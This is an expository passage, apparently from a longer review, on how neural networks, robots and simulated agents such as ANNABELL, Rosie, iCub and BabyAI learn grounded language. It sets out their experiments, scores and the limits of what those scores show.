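The errands took place in a house that existed only as text. A description of each room listed the neighbouring rooms and the people or objects in it. The network read all the descriptions and then received an order such as "bring a book to Alfred". It had to issue six commands, two to reach the right room, one to take the book, two to return and one to hand it over. The network was trained on a house of 25 rooms and tested on a different house with 28 possible errands.

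| Examples in training | Errands completed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 92.0% |
| 4 | 96.4% |
| 5 | 100% |

With a single example, the networks completed between 18 and 27 of the 28 errands, depending on which example was used. With five examples, every network completed all 28 in a house it had not trained in. But the object was always two rooms away, as in training, so the test did not cover longer trips.

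### Sentences with new patterns

The hardest test of generalisation used the 462 sentence patterns that Hinaut and Dominey had written for their own network, with a tenth held out at a time. ANNABELL again had to work out who did what to whom. It has no place to record such roles, so the researchers taught it to split a sentence into chunks, such as a noun preceded by "by the", and fed the chunks back in as new sentences. They then asked for each role by name, as in "? agent" for the one who acts.

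| Network | Wrong roles | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|
| ANNABELL | 9.2% | 36.7% |
| Hinaut and Dominey's | 9.2% | 24.4% |

The two networks got the same share of roles wrong, but ANNABELL made mistakes in more sentences. Hinaut and Dominey built their network for this one task and replaced all the nouns and verbs with a marker in advance. ANNABELL was not designed to assign roles and had no such help in telling grammatical words from the others, so its result is respectable. The result is also better evidence of general learning than the scores on questions about people and animals, because the held-out sentences had patterns that were absent from training.

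### Which parts it needed

Golosio and colleagues also disconnected or removed parts of the network before training and measured the effect on the first three subjects, where the complete network averaged 86.5%. A disconnected part still worked, but the central executive got no signal from it when selecting an action.

| Part | No signal to the central executive | Part gone |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence the network is working on | 43.6% | 0% |
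| Comparison structure | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Goal stack | 81.2% | 66.5% |
| Record of previous sentences | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Words in the focus of attention | 86.4% | 0% |

The zeros are expected, because no word can reach the output without a working sentence or a focus of attention. Most of the losses in the middle column are small because the parts hold much of the same information. For instance, the words in the focus of attention usually also appear in the current sentence.

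The comparison structure solves the adding problem, but the network answered about three quarters of the questions without it, which the researchers attribute to how simple most of the questions were. To answer "what is Susan doing?", the network uses the word "Susan" to retrieve a sentence, so the sentence must contain "Susan" and there is little left to compare. Lessons like "tell me a reptile" do not need the comparison structure either, although the preprint had presented it as one of two key features behind that example. The scores in the table therefore reflect routine lookups more than the kind of reasoning in the age question.

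### Beside a real child

In December 2015, Nextgov's *This Is What Happens When an AI System Learns to Talk* reported that ANNABELL could answer questions "with the fluency of a four-year-old child". Golosio and colleagues claimed only that they had tested it on sentences at about the level of a four-year-old. They did not report how four-year-olds would do on the same questions, and their one direct comparison with a child was a conversation.

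The child was David, aged five years and ten months, whose talk with his mother at home is in a large public collection of such recordings. The researchers guessed what he had done before the conversation. Perhaps a relative had taken him to play video games, and his kindergarten had planned a party where each child dressed as a letter of the alphabet. They typed these events in as 52 statements. For the lessons they wrote 44 other statements with similar grammar, in which the girl plays hide-and-seek in a park and watches her cousin tidy up toys. To teach the network to recite a list, as David does with the names of the letters, they used the Fantastic Four and the seven kings of Rome.

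In the test, ANNABELL sometimes did better than David. When his mother asked how many games he had played, he didn't know. ANNABELL numbered Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Donkey Kong and gave the total as three. David thought he would wear his costume on May 3, and his mother corrected him to May 12. In ANNABELL's version, the teacher suggested May 3 and the network kept to May 12. ANNABELL used 111 words, 75 of them different, and David used 134, 86 of them different.

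The similar word counts mean little, because the researchers wrote the statements while looking at David's side of the conversation. The network could recall the games and the date because both were in its stored sentences. David also did things that the lessons had not covered, such as objecting that he had already told his mother when she asked him again about the letter C. The researchers did not score the conversation, because it did not suit the method they had used for the other sessions.

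### A second language

If ANNABELL's routes are general, they should work in other languages. Jorgji, Golosio and colleagues (2018), in *Annabell, a cognitive system able to learn different languages*, translated part of the session on people into Albanian and trained the same network on it without changing its design. They asked it 128 questions in each language.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
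|---|---|---|---|
| English | 115 (89.84%) | 13 | 0 |
| Albanian | 110 (85.94%) | 12 | 6 |

The network mostly failed on the same questions in both languages, which suggests that its limits lie more in its procedures than in either language. However, Jorgji and colleagues had to adapt the Albanian to the network. The plural of "vella" (brother) is "vellezer", and since the network gives the two words unrelated codes, it could not connect a question about brothers with a fact about a brother. The researchers therefore wrote the plural as "vella -ezer", which is not correct Albanian. "Older" and "younger" take three words each, so one question about ages had eleven words, and the network lost the last one because it could hold only ten. Joining some of the words with underscores solved that. Long words remained a problem, and the phrase for photo albums, typed as a single word, came out as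 "albume_fotografpolice".

A network trained in both languages answered each question in the language of the question. When Jorgji and colleagues taught it to answer an English question about its mother in Albanian, it did so just as readily. The network has no representation of separate languages, only sentences that resemble one another more or less. To connect "your mother" with "mami yt", it needed a sentence stating that they meant the same. Jorgji and colleagues point out that a bilingual child can link "Mum" and "mami" more directly, because the child hears both words when the mother is there. *Modeling Multiple Language Learning in a Developmental Cognitive Architecture* (Giorgi, Golosio and colleagues, 2021) later extended the work to four languages.

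ANNABELL cannot perceive the things its words refer to. The word "turtle" leads it only to sentences that contain "turtle", and the words in those sentences lead only to more sentences, as with Harnad's reader who has only a Chinese dictionary. Golosio and colleagues state that its language is not grounded, and that grounding it would take a visual system or some other way to perceive and act. *Learning Actions From Natural Language Instructions Using an ON-World Embodied Cognitive Architecture* describes a later attempt to build on ANNABELL by teaching actions to a system with a body.

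## Robots taught words and tasks by instruction, 2009 to 2021

A person sitting across a table from a robot can show it things, which ANNABELL's teacher could not do, but the robot then has to find out what each word refers to. If the person says "green" while the robot touches a green cup at the front of the table, the word might mean the colour, the cup, its place or the touching. Rosie, a robot developed at the University of Michigan, asks its instructor. Robots developed by a Japanese research programme inferred the meaning from which words and scenes occurred together over dozens of trials. When ANNABELL later received a body, an image classifier with English labels provided the meanings in advance.

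### Rosie asks its instructor

Rosie runs on Soar, a cognitive architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created in the early 1980s. Soar stores its skills as if-then rules. When the rules do not determine what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and sets up a smaller problem whose solution would let it continue. A mechanism called chunking then turns the solution into a new rule, so Soar can avoid the same impasse later. If Rosie reaches an impasse because it lacks a word or a procedure, it asks its instructor a question.

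The robot, Rosie, is an arm over a table, with a depth camera above it, some foam blocks, and areas that stand for a pantry, a stove and so on. The instructor types sentences and can click on a block in the live picture to point it out. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2012) describes how Rosie learns a word like "orange". Rosie asks whether the word names a colour, a size or a shape. If the instructor says it is a colour, Rosie creates an internal symbol, links the word to it, and stores the block's average red, green and blue values as an example. To name the colour of another block, it looks for the most similar stored examples. Because the symbol is separate from the word, two words can have the same meaning, and "orange" can also name a shape.

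Rosie learns prepositions using a fixed set of spatial comparisons. If the first example of "left of" shows a square in line with a circle, Rosie records that the square must be further left and exactly in line. From two more examples, with the square a little nearer and a little further away, it learns that the square does not have to be in line. Rosie also records the range of distances in the examples, which is wide for "left of" and narrow for "near".

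The company Soar Technology ran the tests. Rosie received a correction only when it gave a wrong answer or no answer, so the number of corrections shows how many examples it needed.

| Kind of word | Examples needed, on average | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 per word | 100% |
| Size | 1.5 per word | 100% |
| Shape | 12.9 per word | 96% |
| Preposition | 3.17 per word | 94% |
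| Verb | 1.26 per type of command | 100% |

Rosie needed only one example of each colour because it had so little left to learn. The instructor had said that the word was a colour, every block had a single colour, and the designers had chosen measurements that separate colours well. Rosie could not have learned "striped", because none of its measurements captures stripes. The figure for shapes may make the learning method look worse than it is, because the difficulty lay in what the camera measured. But the test used only twelve objects, shown repeatedly. If all four shapes were among them, Rosie needed about fifty corrections on twelve objects, so 96% is weak evidence that it would recognise a new triangle.

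Rosie generalised verbs better. The command to move one thing to the right of another had 64 versions, and Rosie could carry out all of them after two examples. In a test that mixed nine nouns and adjectives, three prepositions and three actions, the first command led to 24 exchanges because nearly every word in it was new. By the end, Rosie could act on a command without asking anything.

### One lesson in storing things

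*Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) describes a lesson on the verb "store". Rosie first asks for the goal of the task and then, after each step, asks what to do next.

| What the instructor types | What Rosie stores |
|---|---|
| "Store the red cylinder" | A frame for the verb, with an empty slot for the thing to store |
| The goal: the cylinder is in the pantry and the pantry is closed | The goal, with the slot in place of the cylinder, and a rule for recognising when the task is finished |
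| "Open the pantry" | A record of the scene and of this step |
| "Move the red cylinder to the pantry" | A record of the scene and of this step |
| "Close the pantry" | A record of the scene and of this step |
| "You are done" | Rules for choosing each step in future |

Most of the learning happens in the last turn. Rosie returns to the scene in which the lesson began and simulates the instructed steps, using built-in models of what each action does, until it reaches the goal. Chunking then makes rules that contain only the facts on which the simulation depended. One rule is, roughly, that if the task is to store an object, the object is in the pantry and the pantry is open, then close the pantry. The rule leaves out the block's color, shape and position on the table because the simulation did not depend on them. One lesson with one block can therefore cover the others, whereas a system that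 had to find the relevant facts by comparing many examples would need many lessons.

Rosie also has to determine which parts of the lesson may vary. It replaces anything named in the command with a slot and keeps everything else fixed, so it can store other objects, but only in the pantry. If the pantry became a slot too, "store the red cylinder" would no longer specify where the cylinder goes. But Mohan and Laird acknowledge that the rule is too crude for a real kitchen, because people store eggs and rice in different places.

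The instructor can leave out steps if Rosie is allowed to search for them. Before asking what to do next, Rosie uses its knowledge of its own actions to try out sequences in simulation, up to a set length. With no search, it needed the instructor for every step of "store". With a search four actions deep, it needed only the goal and found the whole sequence itself, though this took more computing time.

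Mohan and Laird taught Rosie seven tasks in a row, and it needed fewer exchanges to learn a task when it could reuse earlier tasks. Serving, for example, means cooking something and then placing it on the table. "Place" had 128 possible commands, but after six lessons Rosie needed only the command. These results come from a simulator, though a sample run on the real arm gave consistent results.

*Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, by Laird, Mohan and colleagues, defines interactive task learning as learning a new task from scratch through exchanges with a teacher, including what counts as success and which moves are allowed. By then Rosie could learn more than forty games and puzzles, such as tic-tac-toe and the Tower of Hanoi, and had run on three different robots with the same learning methods. Once it had learned a puzzle's rules, it searched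 for a solution itself, so the teacher did not need to know one. In *A Demonstration of Compositional Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (Mininger and Laird, 2022), Rosie learned to patrol a simulated barracks in a single session. The instructor broke "Inspect the eastern sentry post" down into going there, turning on the lights, fetching a fire extinguisher, making sure there was a sentry, and turning off the lights.

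Rosie's speed depends on controlled conditions. Laird and colleagues needed a fairly stable setting, and perception and movement accurate enough that Rosie never had to reason about uncertainty. The designers supplied an English grammar with a dictionary of parts of speech, the basic actions and the models of their effects. They also assumed that instructors make no mistakes, whereas the ITALK volunteers praised a robot for non-words.

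### Categories from sight, touch and sound

Uncertainty is central to the Japanese programme, symbol emergence in robotics. In *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015) object to treating a symbol as a fixed label that a designer attaches to a thing, because people's categories differ and a language changes as its speakers use it. They want a robot to form categories from its own experience and then adjust them to the words people around it use.

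One of their main tools is adapted from latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for sorting documents by topic. It treats each document as an unordered collection of words and assumes that each word came from a hidden topic. A topic gives each word a probability, so "goal" is likely under football and unlikely under cookery. From the documents alone, the program infers the topics that best explain them. Tomoaki Nakamura, Takayuki Nagai and others replaced the documents with objects and the topics with kinds of object. Their robot turns an object in its hand to photograph it from many sides, squeezes it several times with pressure sensors, and shakes it in front of a microphone. The program reduces the readings to counts of recurring features, which take the place of word counts, and looks for hidden categories that explain the sights, sounds and touch together.

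Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot has formed two categories of objects. Objects in the first rattle 90% of the time when shaken, and objects in the second 10% of the time. A new object's appearance makes it three times as likely to belong to the first category as to the second. Before shaking it, the robot can calculate the probability of a rattle as 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it shakes the object and hears a rattle, the odds in favour of the first category rise from 3:1 to 27:1. The model can treat a word as another kind of sensor reading. If people have said "maraca" mostly about objects in the first category, the robot can now name this one, and hearing "maraca" would lead it to expect a rattle.

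The basic method must be given the number of categories in advance. A later version estimates this number from the data. Others form subcategories, such as plastic bottles within water containers, or concepts such as "soft" and "green" that apply to different kinds of object.

Taniguchi and colleagues report that a robot sorted a large number of household objects much as people do, without any words. They conclude that a learner does not need a human language to form human-like categories. Steels and Kaplan had argued nearly the opposite, but their sorting program could use only colour, whereas this robot could lift, feel and shake objects. Whether words are necessary may therefore depend on how much the learner can sense, at least for household objects. Handling objects would not teach a robot the conventions of its language, such as which side of a tree counts as the front.

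### Twenty to forty scenes with a robot

In *Cross-Situational Learning with Bayesian Generative Models for Multimodal Category and Word Learning*, Taniguchi, Taniguchi and Cangelosi (2017) taught an iCub words, first in simulation and then with the real robot. In each trial, one to three household objects lay on a table. The robot chose one, looked at it, and then reached for it, touched it, grasped it or kept looking. A tutor described the event in up to four words, such as "touch left red box", in varying order. The simulated experiment used 14 different words for actions, positions, colours and kinds of object.

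The model sorts what the robot senses into separate categories for each of these four channels. It also assumes that each word in a sentence is about one channel, and that the robot has to find out which. Let $F_n$ be the channel assigned to the $n$-th word, and let $\theta_{F_n}(w_n)$ be the probability of that word given the category the robot currently perceives in that channel. The probability of the whole sentence is then

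$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N\mid F)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}\theta_{F_n}(w_n)$$

In an example with invented probabilities, the model must match the words "green" and "cup" to colour and kind of object. Given the colour in view, "green" has a probability of 0.6 and "cup" 0.1. Given the kind of object in view, "green" has 0.2 and "cup" 0.5. The correct assignment scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the reverse 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the correct one is favoured by 15 to 1. At the start of learning, the probabilities are uninformative, so this comparison is too. The program begins with arbitrary guesses about every category and assignment, then revises them a few at a time, based on the others, for 200 rounds. It comes to link "green" with colour because colour is what stays the same across the many scenes in which the tutor says the word.

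The researchers added a rule that a sentence mentions each channel at most once. Psychologists have proposed a similar bias in children, who tend to assume that a thing has only one name. In the example above, the rule excludes the possibilities that both words describe colour (0.06) or both describe the kind of object (0.10), which raises the share of the correct assignment from 63% to 94%. For a sentence of four words, it cuts the possible assignments from 256 to 24. The table shows how often the robot assigned a word to the right channel. A random choice would be right about a quarter of the time.

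| Robot and number of trials | Words the tutor left out | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 20 | None | 97.0% | 75.9% |
| Simulated, 20 | 40% | 55.6% | 52.9% |
| Simulated, 40 | None | 98.9% | 83.4% |
| Simulated, 40 | 40% | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| Real, 25 | None | 86.6% | 72.3% |
| Real, 40 | None | 98.8% | 76.3% |

The rule helps a good deal, but the tutor's sentences always obeyed it, so the designers had in effect built a fact about the tutor into the learner. "Put the red cup beside the blue box" would break the rule twice.

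The high percentages also measure less than they seem to, because a robot can discover that "cup" is a word for a kind of object without being able to tell cups from balls. The real robot's ability to tell categories apart was scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the true categories. After 40 full sentences, it scored 0.96 for positions and 0.69 for colours, but only 0.30 for actions and 0.24 for kinds of object. It often confused "reach" with "touch", which differ only in whether the hand makes contact.

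In one run it formed separate colour categories for bright green and dark green, and learned that "green" covers both. Words did little to improve the categories themselves. In the simulator, after 20 trials, the score for positions was 0.61 with full sentences and 0.43 with no words, while the scores for the other three channels hardly changed.

The researchers then gave the robots twelve new commands, with new arrangements of objects and no cue from a tutor about which object was meant. The simulated and the real robot each chose the right object every time, probably because position and colour were often enough to identify it. Eight people watched videos of the simulated robot's actions and picked the word that fitted best. Their choices matched the command 60% of the time, against 26% for an earlier method that linked every word to every channel. When the real robot described its own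 actions after 40 trials, 72% of its words were correct.

The program received every word correctly and already separated, and it used a neural network trained beforehand on labelled photographs to describe the objects. It knew which object the tutor was talking about, since the tutor always described the one the robot had chosen. It did not have to be told that "green" is a colour, which Rosie learns by asking, and it could learn from incomplete sentences.

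*Collective predictive coding hypothesis* later extended this kind of mathematics from one learner to a community, treating the emergence of shared symbols as inference carried out jointly by all its members.

### ANNABELL makes tea

Ioanna Giorgi, Angelo Cangelosi and Giovanni Masala connected ANNABELL to NAO, a small humanoid robot, in *Learning Actions From Natural Language Instructions Using an ON-World Embodied Cognitive Architecture*. ANNABELL works only on sentences, so they turned what the robot saw into words. AlexNet, a pretrained image classifier, labels the camera picture, and the program puts an underscore before the label. If the tutor holds up a ball and says "This is a ball", ANNABELL receives "This is a ball _ball" and stores the pair "_ball ball". The underscored word stands for the thing seen and the plain word for its name.

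The researchers taught the robot three kinds of question with a dog, a frog and a snake. It had to say what an animal was and what class it belonged to, pick which of two animals fitted a description, and name the one missing from a group of three. Then they held up printed pictures of ten new animals and told the robot about them. It answered 94% of 750 test phrases correctly without any further training of the network. The researchers asked about five of the ten animals before teaching the robot about them. The robot said it didn't know, and after hearing the answers, it got all five right.

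The test was less varied than its 750 phrases might make it seem. The missing-animal game accounts for 360 of them, covering every possible trio of the ten animals with each member missing in turn, and another 360 ask about pairs of the same ten. Still, the score shows that ANNABELL could apply learned procedures to facts it had only just received, as it had in typed conversation.

It shows much less about linking words to things, because the classifier had done that before the lesson began. When the robot said it didn't know what an elephant was, it had received the question "what is this _elephant?" The label was already the English word with an underscore in front. The robot only had to learn that the two strings belong together, whereas CELL had to find both the word and the category. An animal missing from the classifier's labels would have had no correct underscored word.

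For actions, the researchers recorded NAO's movements in advance and gave each recording a name such as "_grasp" or "_lift". The tutor says a single word to create a pair such as "_grasp grasp", then explains that taking the mug means grasping and lifting it. On the command "Nao take the mug", ANNABELL assembles "take _mug _grasp _lift", which triggers the two recordings in order. "Take" has no movement of its own, so there is no "_take". "Make me a tea" joins longer sequences of this sort for a mug, a bottle of water and a teabag. The researchers then taught the robot new objects and steps for making juice, with a glass, a knife and an orange, and toast, with bread, cheese and ham, and it carried out both tasks.

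Cangelosi and Riga's simulated robot had also learned "grab" and "carry" from definitions, but by changing the connections that produced its movements. ANNABELL stores a list of names for recordings, which is easier to extend and lets "take" mean different steps for different objects. But each new task had to involve exactly three objects with three steps for each, in sentences like those from the tea lesson, and two successful tasks are too few to measure how well the method works. The movements were also only a demonstration, since the robot could check that an object was present but could not follow its position while handling it.

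The 94% also excludes errors in speech and image recognition. The system paused for three seconds so that a person could check the recognised speech and the image label, and the tutor repeated anything that had gone wrong. The researchers counted only answers to input free of significant errors, because they wanted to test the language network and not the robot's cameras and microphones. This is a fair way to test the network, but it does not measure how often the robot would correctly answer a person who simply talked to it. The researchers describe the robot's embodiment as weak, meaning that it acts in its environment without being fully part of it.

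### What each approach gains and builds in

| | Main gain | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Rosie | Learns a whole task from one or a few lessons, and asks for what is missing | Grammar, basic actions, models of their effects, measurements for colour, size and shape |
| Symbol emergence | Forms its own categories and tolerates noise and missing words | The channels, the form of the categories, correct words, features from a trained image network |
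| ANNABELL on NAO | Applies learned procedures to new objects without retraining | Object labels, recorded movements, sentence patterns, a person to filter errors |

Romero, Bellas and Duro (2023) describe a similar trade-off across the field in *A Perspective on Lifelong Open-Ended Learning Autonomy for Robotics through Cognitive Architectures*. Symbolic architectures plan and reason well but need a lot of knowledge from their designers and adapt poorly to real surroundings. Neural ones can build knowledge from experience but learn slowly and are hard to inspect. ANNABELL on NAO is a neural network, yet it learns fast. However, it takes in only ready-made symbols, so it shares the weakness of the symbolic designs.

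Some of the borrowed parts could be replaced. Henry and Kennington (2024), in *Unsupervised, Bottom-up Category Discovery for Symbol Grounding with a Curious Robot*, had a small wheeled robot explore a white box containing a toy cat and a toy elephant, an even simpler setting than Rosie's table. The robot formed categories from what it saw and only then attached words to them. They first used an image model trained together with text, but thought this conflicted with their aim of learning as children do, so they switched to one trained largely without labels. *VAL* (2023) kept an instructor who teaches tasks and answers questions, and used GPT, a text-trained model, to interpret the instructions.

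## Agents taught in simulated worlds, from 2017

Rosie and ANNABELL on NAO both learned directly from a person, who can give perhaps a few hundred lessons. That may be enough for a system with a built-in grammar and ready-made actions, but a neural network that starts from nothing and learns by trial and error needs far more. From 2017, several groups therefore trained learners, called agents, in simulated worlds, as Minsky had recommended for Cog, with a program as the tutor. The program can give millions of lessons, rearrange the objects for each one, and reward the agent exactly when it has followed the instruction.

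### Learning to pick the pink striped ladder

Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, trained an agent at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The agent sees small colour images of simulated rooms from its own viewpoint and receives a typed instruction such as "pick the pink striped ladder". The rooms might contain that ladder, a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. The agent gains a reward for picking the right object and loses points for picking any other.

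The method is reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, at first more or less at random, and adjusts its connections so that actions followed by a reward become more likely. It has to discover that objects differ from walls, that it helps to look where it is going, and that the words matter.

In the simplest test, the agent stood in one room with two objects and received a single word, one of 59 for shapes, colours, sizes, shades and patterns. With rewards alone, it learned nothing even after millions of lessons. A reward arrives only when the agent picks an object, which can take hundreds of steps, whereas a new image arrives at every step. The researchers therefore gave the agent extra tasks that use the images. It had to predict the next image from the present one and its own action, much as Sugita and Tani's networks had learned by predicting their next input, and to guess the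 words of the instruction from what it saw. It also had to predict rewards and to re-estimate, from stored experience, how much reward to expect. The agent with all four extra tasks learned fastest.

After learning about 90% of the possible pairs of colour and shape, the agent also picked the right object for the pairs it had not trained on. It needed fewer lessons to do this when it had trained only on two-word phrases, and so had to work out what "blue" and "ladder" each mean. "Larger" and "smaller" carried over almost perfectly to new shapes. "Lighter" and "darker" carried over to new colours less well, though clearly better than chance. These results come from the best five of sixteen runs with different settings, so a typical run did worse.

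*Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World* (2018) describes a parallel effort in a simulated world called XWORLD. By then several other groups were training agents to follow language in simulation.

### How many lessons BabyAI needed

These agents still needed more lessons than a person could give. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simulated world for measuring that gap, a flat grid of tiles with balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it, as codes for the type and colour of each object.

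The instructions are in Baby Language, an artificial subset of English with four commands ("go to", "pick up", "open" and "put next to"), six colours and phrases such as "on your left". Connecting words allow longer instructions like "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you". The grammar produces about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ instructions, and a program checks whether the agent has carried one out. An agent that succeeds after $n$ of the $n_{max}$ allowed steps earns a reward of $1-0.9\,n/n_{max}$, and one that fails earns zero. Success in a quarter of the allowed steps earns 0.775.

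In the first of nineteen levels, the agent only has to reach the single object in an empty room. The last, BossLevel, combines everything, including locked doors whose keys the instruction does not mention. The tutor is a hand-written program that can demonstrate any level, using only the tiles it has already seen. For six levels, the researchers estimated how many demonstrations an agent needs to succeed 99% of the time, and how many attempts it needs if it learns from rewards instead.

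| Level | What the agent has to do | Demonstrations | Attempts with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Go to a red ball among grey boxes | 8,000–12,000 | 16,000–17,000 |
| GoToRedBall | The same, among objects of any colour | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| GoToLocal | Go to any named object in one room | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1.1 million |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, described partly by its position | 204,000–241,000 | 1.4–1.6 million |
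| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |
| GoTo | Go to a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341,000–409,000 | 816,000–2 million |

If a person needed ten seconds for each demonstration, teaching GoToLocal would take more than 400 hours. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning from a real person would require methods at least a thousand times more efficient. Rosie had needed far fewer lessons, but it started with the grammar and basic actions that the BabyAI agent had to learn.

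Even after a million demonstrations, the agent completed only 77% of BossLevel tasks. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4% with three small changes to the network and the encoding of the tiles.

### Does the order of the lessons matter?

Ordered lessons usually helped these agents, and the agents could not learn some hard tasks without them. But in BabyAI, where researchers counted the demonstrations an agent needed, practising an easier level first cut that number by at most about two thirds, and one badly chosen first level slowed learning.

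Teaching in stages had its largest effect in Hermann and colleagues' simulated rooms. The agent needed four lessons to learn to fetch an object from the room with a particular floor colour. Each lesson had a larger layout or more words, and the agent could solve it only after solving the one before. In another experiment, a single agent had to pick objects by their colour, by what they were next to, and by the room they were in. It failed to learn this from scratch in two rooms joined by a corridor, but it mastered that layout after starting in one room where patches of floor colour stood in for separate rooms.

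Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, compared two ways of teaching an agent 40 shape words. One agent met all 40 at once. The other started with two, then moved to five, ten and finally 40, advancing each time it had scored almost perfectly over 1,000 lessons. The second agent learned all 40 sooner, though the study shows this only as learning curves and gives no ratio. Early lessons help partly because the agent learns to see and move. But when two agents could both already see and move, the one that knew 20 words learned new ones faster than the one that knew two, so knowing more words must also help.

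In BabyAI, the researchers trained an agent on an easier level and then counted the demonstrations it needed for a harder one.

| Harder level | Practised first | Demonstrations without practice | Demonstrations with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoTo | GoToLocal | 341,000–409,000 | 183,000–216,000 |
| GoTo | GoToObjMaze | 341,000–409,000 | 444,000–602,000 |
| GoTo | Both | 341,000–409,000 | 173,000–216,000 |
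| PickupLoc | GoToLocal | 204,000–241,000 | 71,000–89,000 |
| PutNextLocal | GoToLocal | 245,000–323,000 | 188,000–231,000 |

GoToObjMaze uses the same maze as GoTo, yet agents that practised on it first needed about 40% more demonstrations to learn GoTo. A likely reason is that GoToObjMaze contains only one object, so an agent can succeed while ignoring the instruction and must then unlearn that habit. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues offer no detailed explanation, but take the result as a sign that current methods often cannot make full use of a curriculum.

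The savings must exclude the demonstrations needed to learn GoToLocal, the first level, since PickupLoc after practice took fewer demonstrations than GoToLocal takes by itself. Using the middle of each range, practice saved about 175,000 demonstrations on GoTo, but learning GoToLocal takes about 170,000, so someone who wanted only GoTo would gain almost nothing. The curriculum is useful when one early level prepares for several later ones. GoToLocal helped with three levels, saving about 390,000 demonstrations across them.

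A tutor program that adapted to the learner did better on the easiest level. It demonstrated only missions that the agent had just failed, which cut the number of demonstrations to less than a quarter for GoToRedBallGrey and by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 for GoToRedBall and GoToLocal. The count leaves out the failed attempts, which a human tutor would have had to watch.

Improving the network reduced the number of demonstrations needed at least as much as training on easier levels first. Hui and colleagues' agent mastered GoTo with 100,000 demonstrations, less than a third of the original number, without training on an easier level. Practice on GoToLocal only halved the original number.

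The words an agent has already learned can also affect how it interprets a new one. Children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object's shape. Hill and colleagues tested their 2017 agent for this bias by teaching it that "dax" meant a black pencil, then offering it a blue pencil and a black fork. After learning eight colour words and eight shape words, the agent tended to choose the fork, which matched the pencil's colour. It chose by shape only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words.

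### What the agent has to see

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues asked which features of a world produce compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of known words. Their agent learned to find every object in a set and to lift some of them. When asked to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. It also succeeded more than 90% of the time at putting objects on a bed or a tray when it had only ever lifted those objects before.

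"Not" was harder. The agent faced two objects and had to find, for example, the one that was not a box. It practised negation with some words, and the researchers then tested it with other words it had met only without "not".

| Words practised with "not" | Correct on those words | Correct on the other words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The agent with six words went to the object it should have avoided more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects in its lessons, which would not help it with a new word. A general rule became useful only when the agent had many words to learn.

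The agent's point of view also affected its success. The researchers taught it to put three objects on a bed, then tested it on the same task with seven others that it had only lifted. An agent that saw a whole grid from above succeeded 40% of the time. This rose to 60% when the view moved with the agent, keeping it in the same place in the image. In a 3D room, where the agent looks out from its own position, it succeeded 63% of the time. A moving view probably helps because an object just ahead looks the same wherever the agent is in the room, so what it learns in one corner applies in the others.

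Another comparison tested two systems on new combinations of colour and shape. A network that saw one still picture of two objects and had to pick the one that matched the instruction got 80% right. An agent with nearly the same network, which could walk up to the objects and see them from many angles, got 100%. Each lesson in effect gave the agent dozens of examples, because it saw dozens of pictures of the same object. This partly supports the view that a body helps with learning language, but here the body provided a stream of varied images, which a simulated body can also do.

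Each comparison of viewpoints used only five copies of the agent. Lifting in this simulator also takes the same movements whatever the object's shape, so "lift" is much easier to generalise than it would be for a robot using a hand.

### A name learned from one exposure

Children can attach a new word to an unfamiliar object after hearing it once, which psychologists call fast-mapping. Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, trained an agent to do the same. In each lesson, the agent first explored a room with three objects. When it looked at one, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The program then moved everything around and gave an instruction like "Pick up a dax". The program reassigned the nonsense names for each lesson, so "dax" could mean a cup in one and a teddy bear in the next. The agent therefore could not store the names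 in its connections and had to remember them from earlier in the lesson.

The researchers compared four kinds of memory, each with and without the extra task of reconstructing what the agent had just seen and read.

| Memory | Rewards only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 33% | 61% |
| Separate store, words and images mixed | 34% | 64% |
| Transformer, the design behind today's text-trained models | 32% | 98% |
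| Separate store, words used to look up images | 33% | 98% |

Choosing at random gives 33%, so rewards alone again taught the agent nothing. The store in the last row keeps each sentence with the image the agent saw at that moment. When told to "Pick up a dax", the agent searches for the most similar stored sentences and retrieves their images. When the researchers cut the memory to 100 steps, about the length of a lesson, this design still scored 98%, while the transformer fell to 73%.

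After training on 20 objects, the agent learned names for new objects almost as well as for the training objects. It did worse with more objects in the room, choosing correctly about 70% of the time with five instead of three, and about half the time with eight. It also had trouble applying a name to a different object of the same kind, such as another cup, and was right about 55% of the time, or 88% if its training had included that step. It could combine a newly learned name with words it had known for a long time, as in "Put the dax on the bed".

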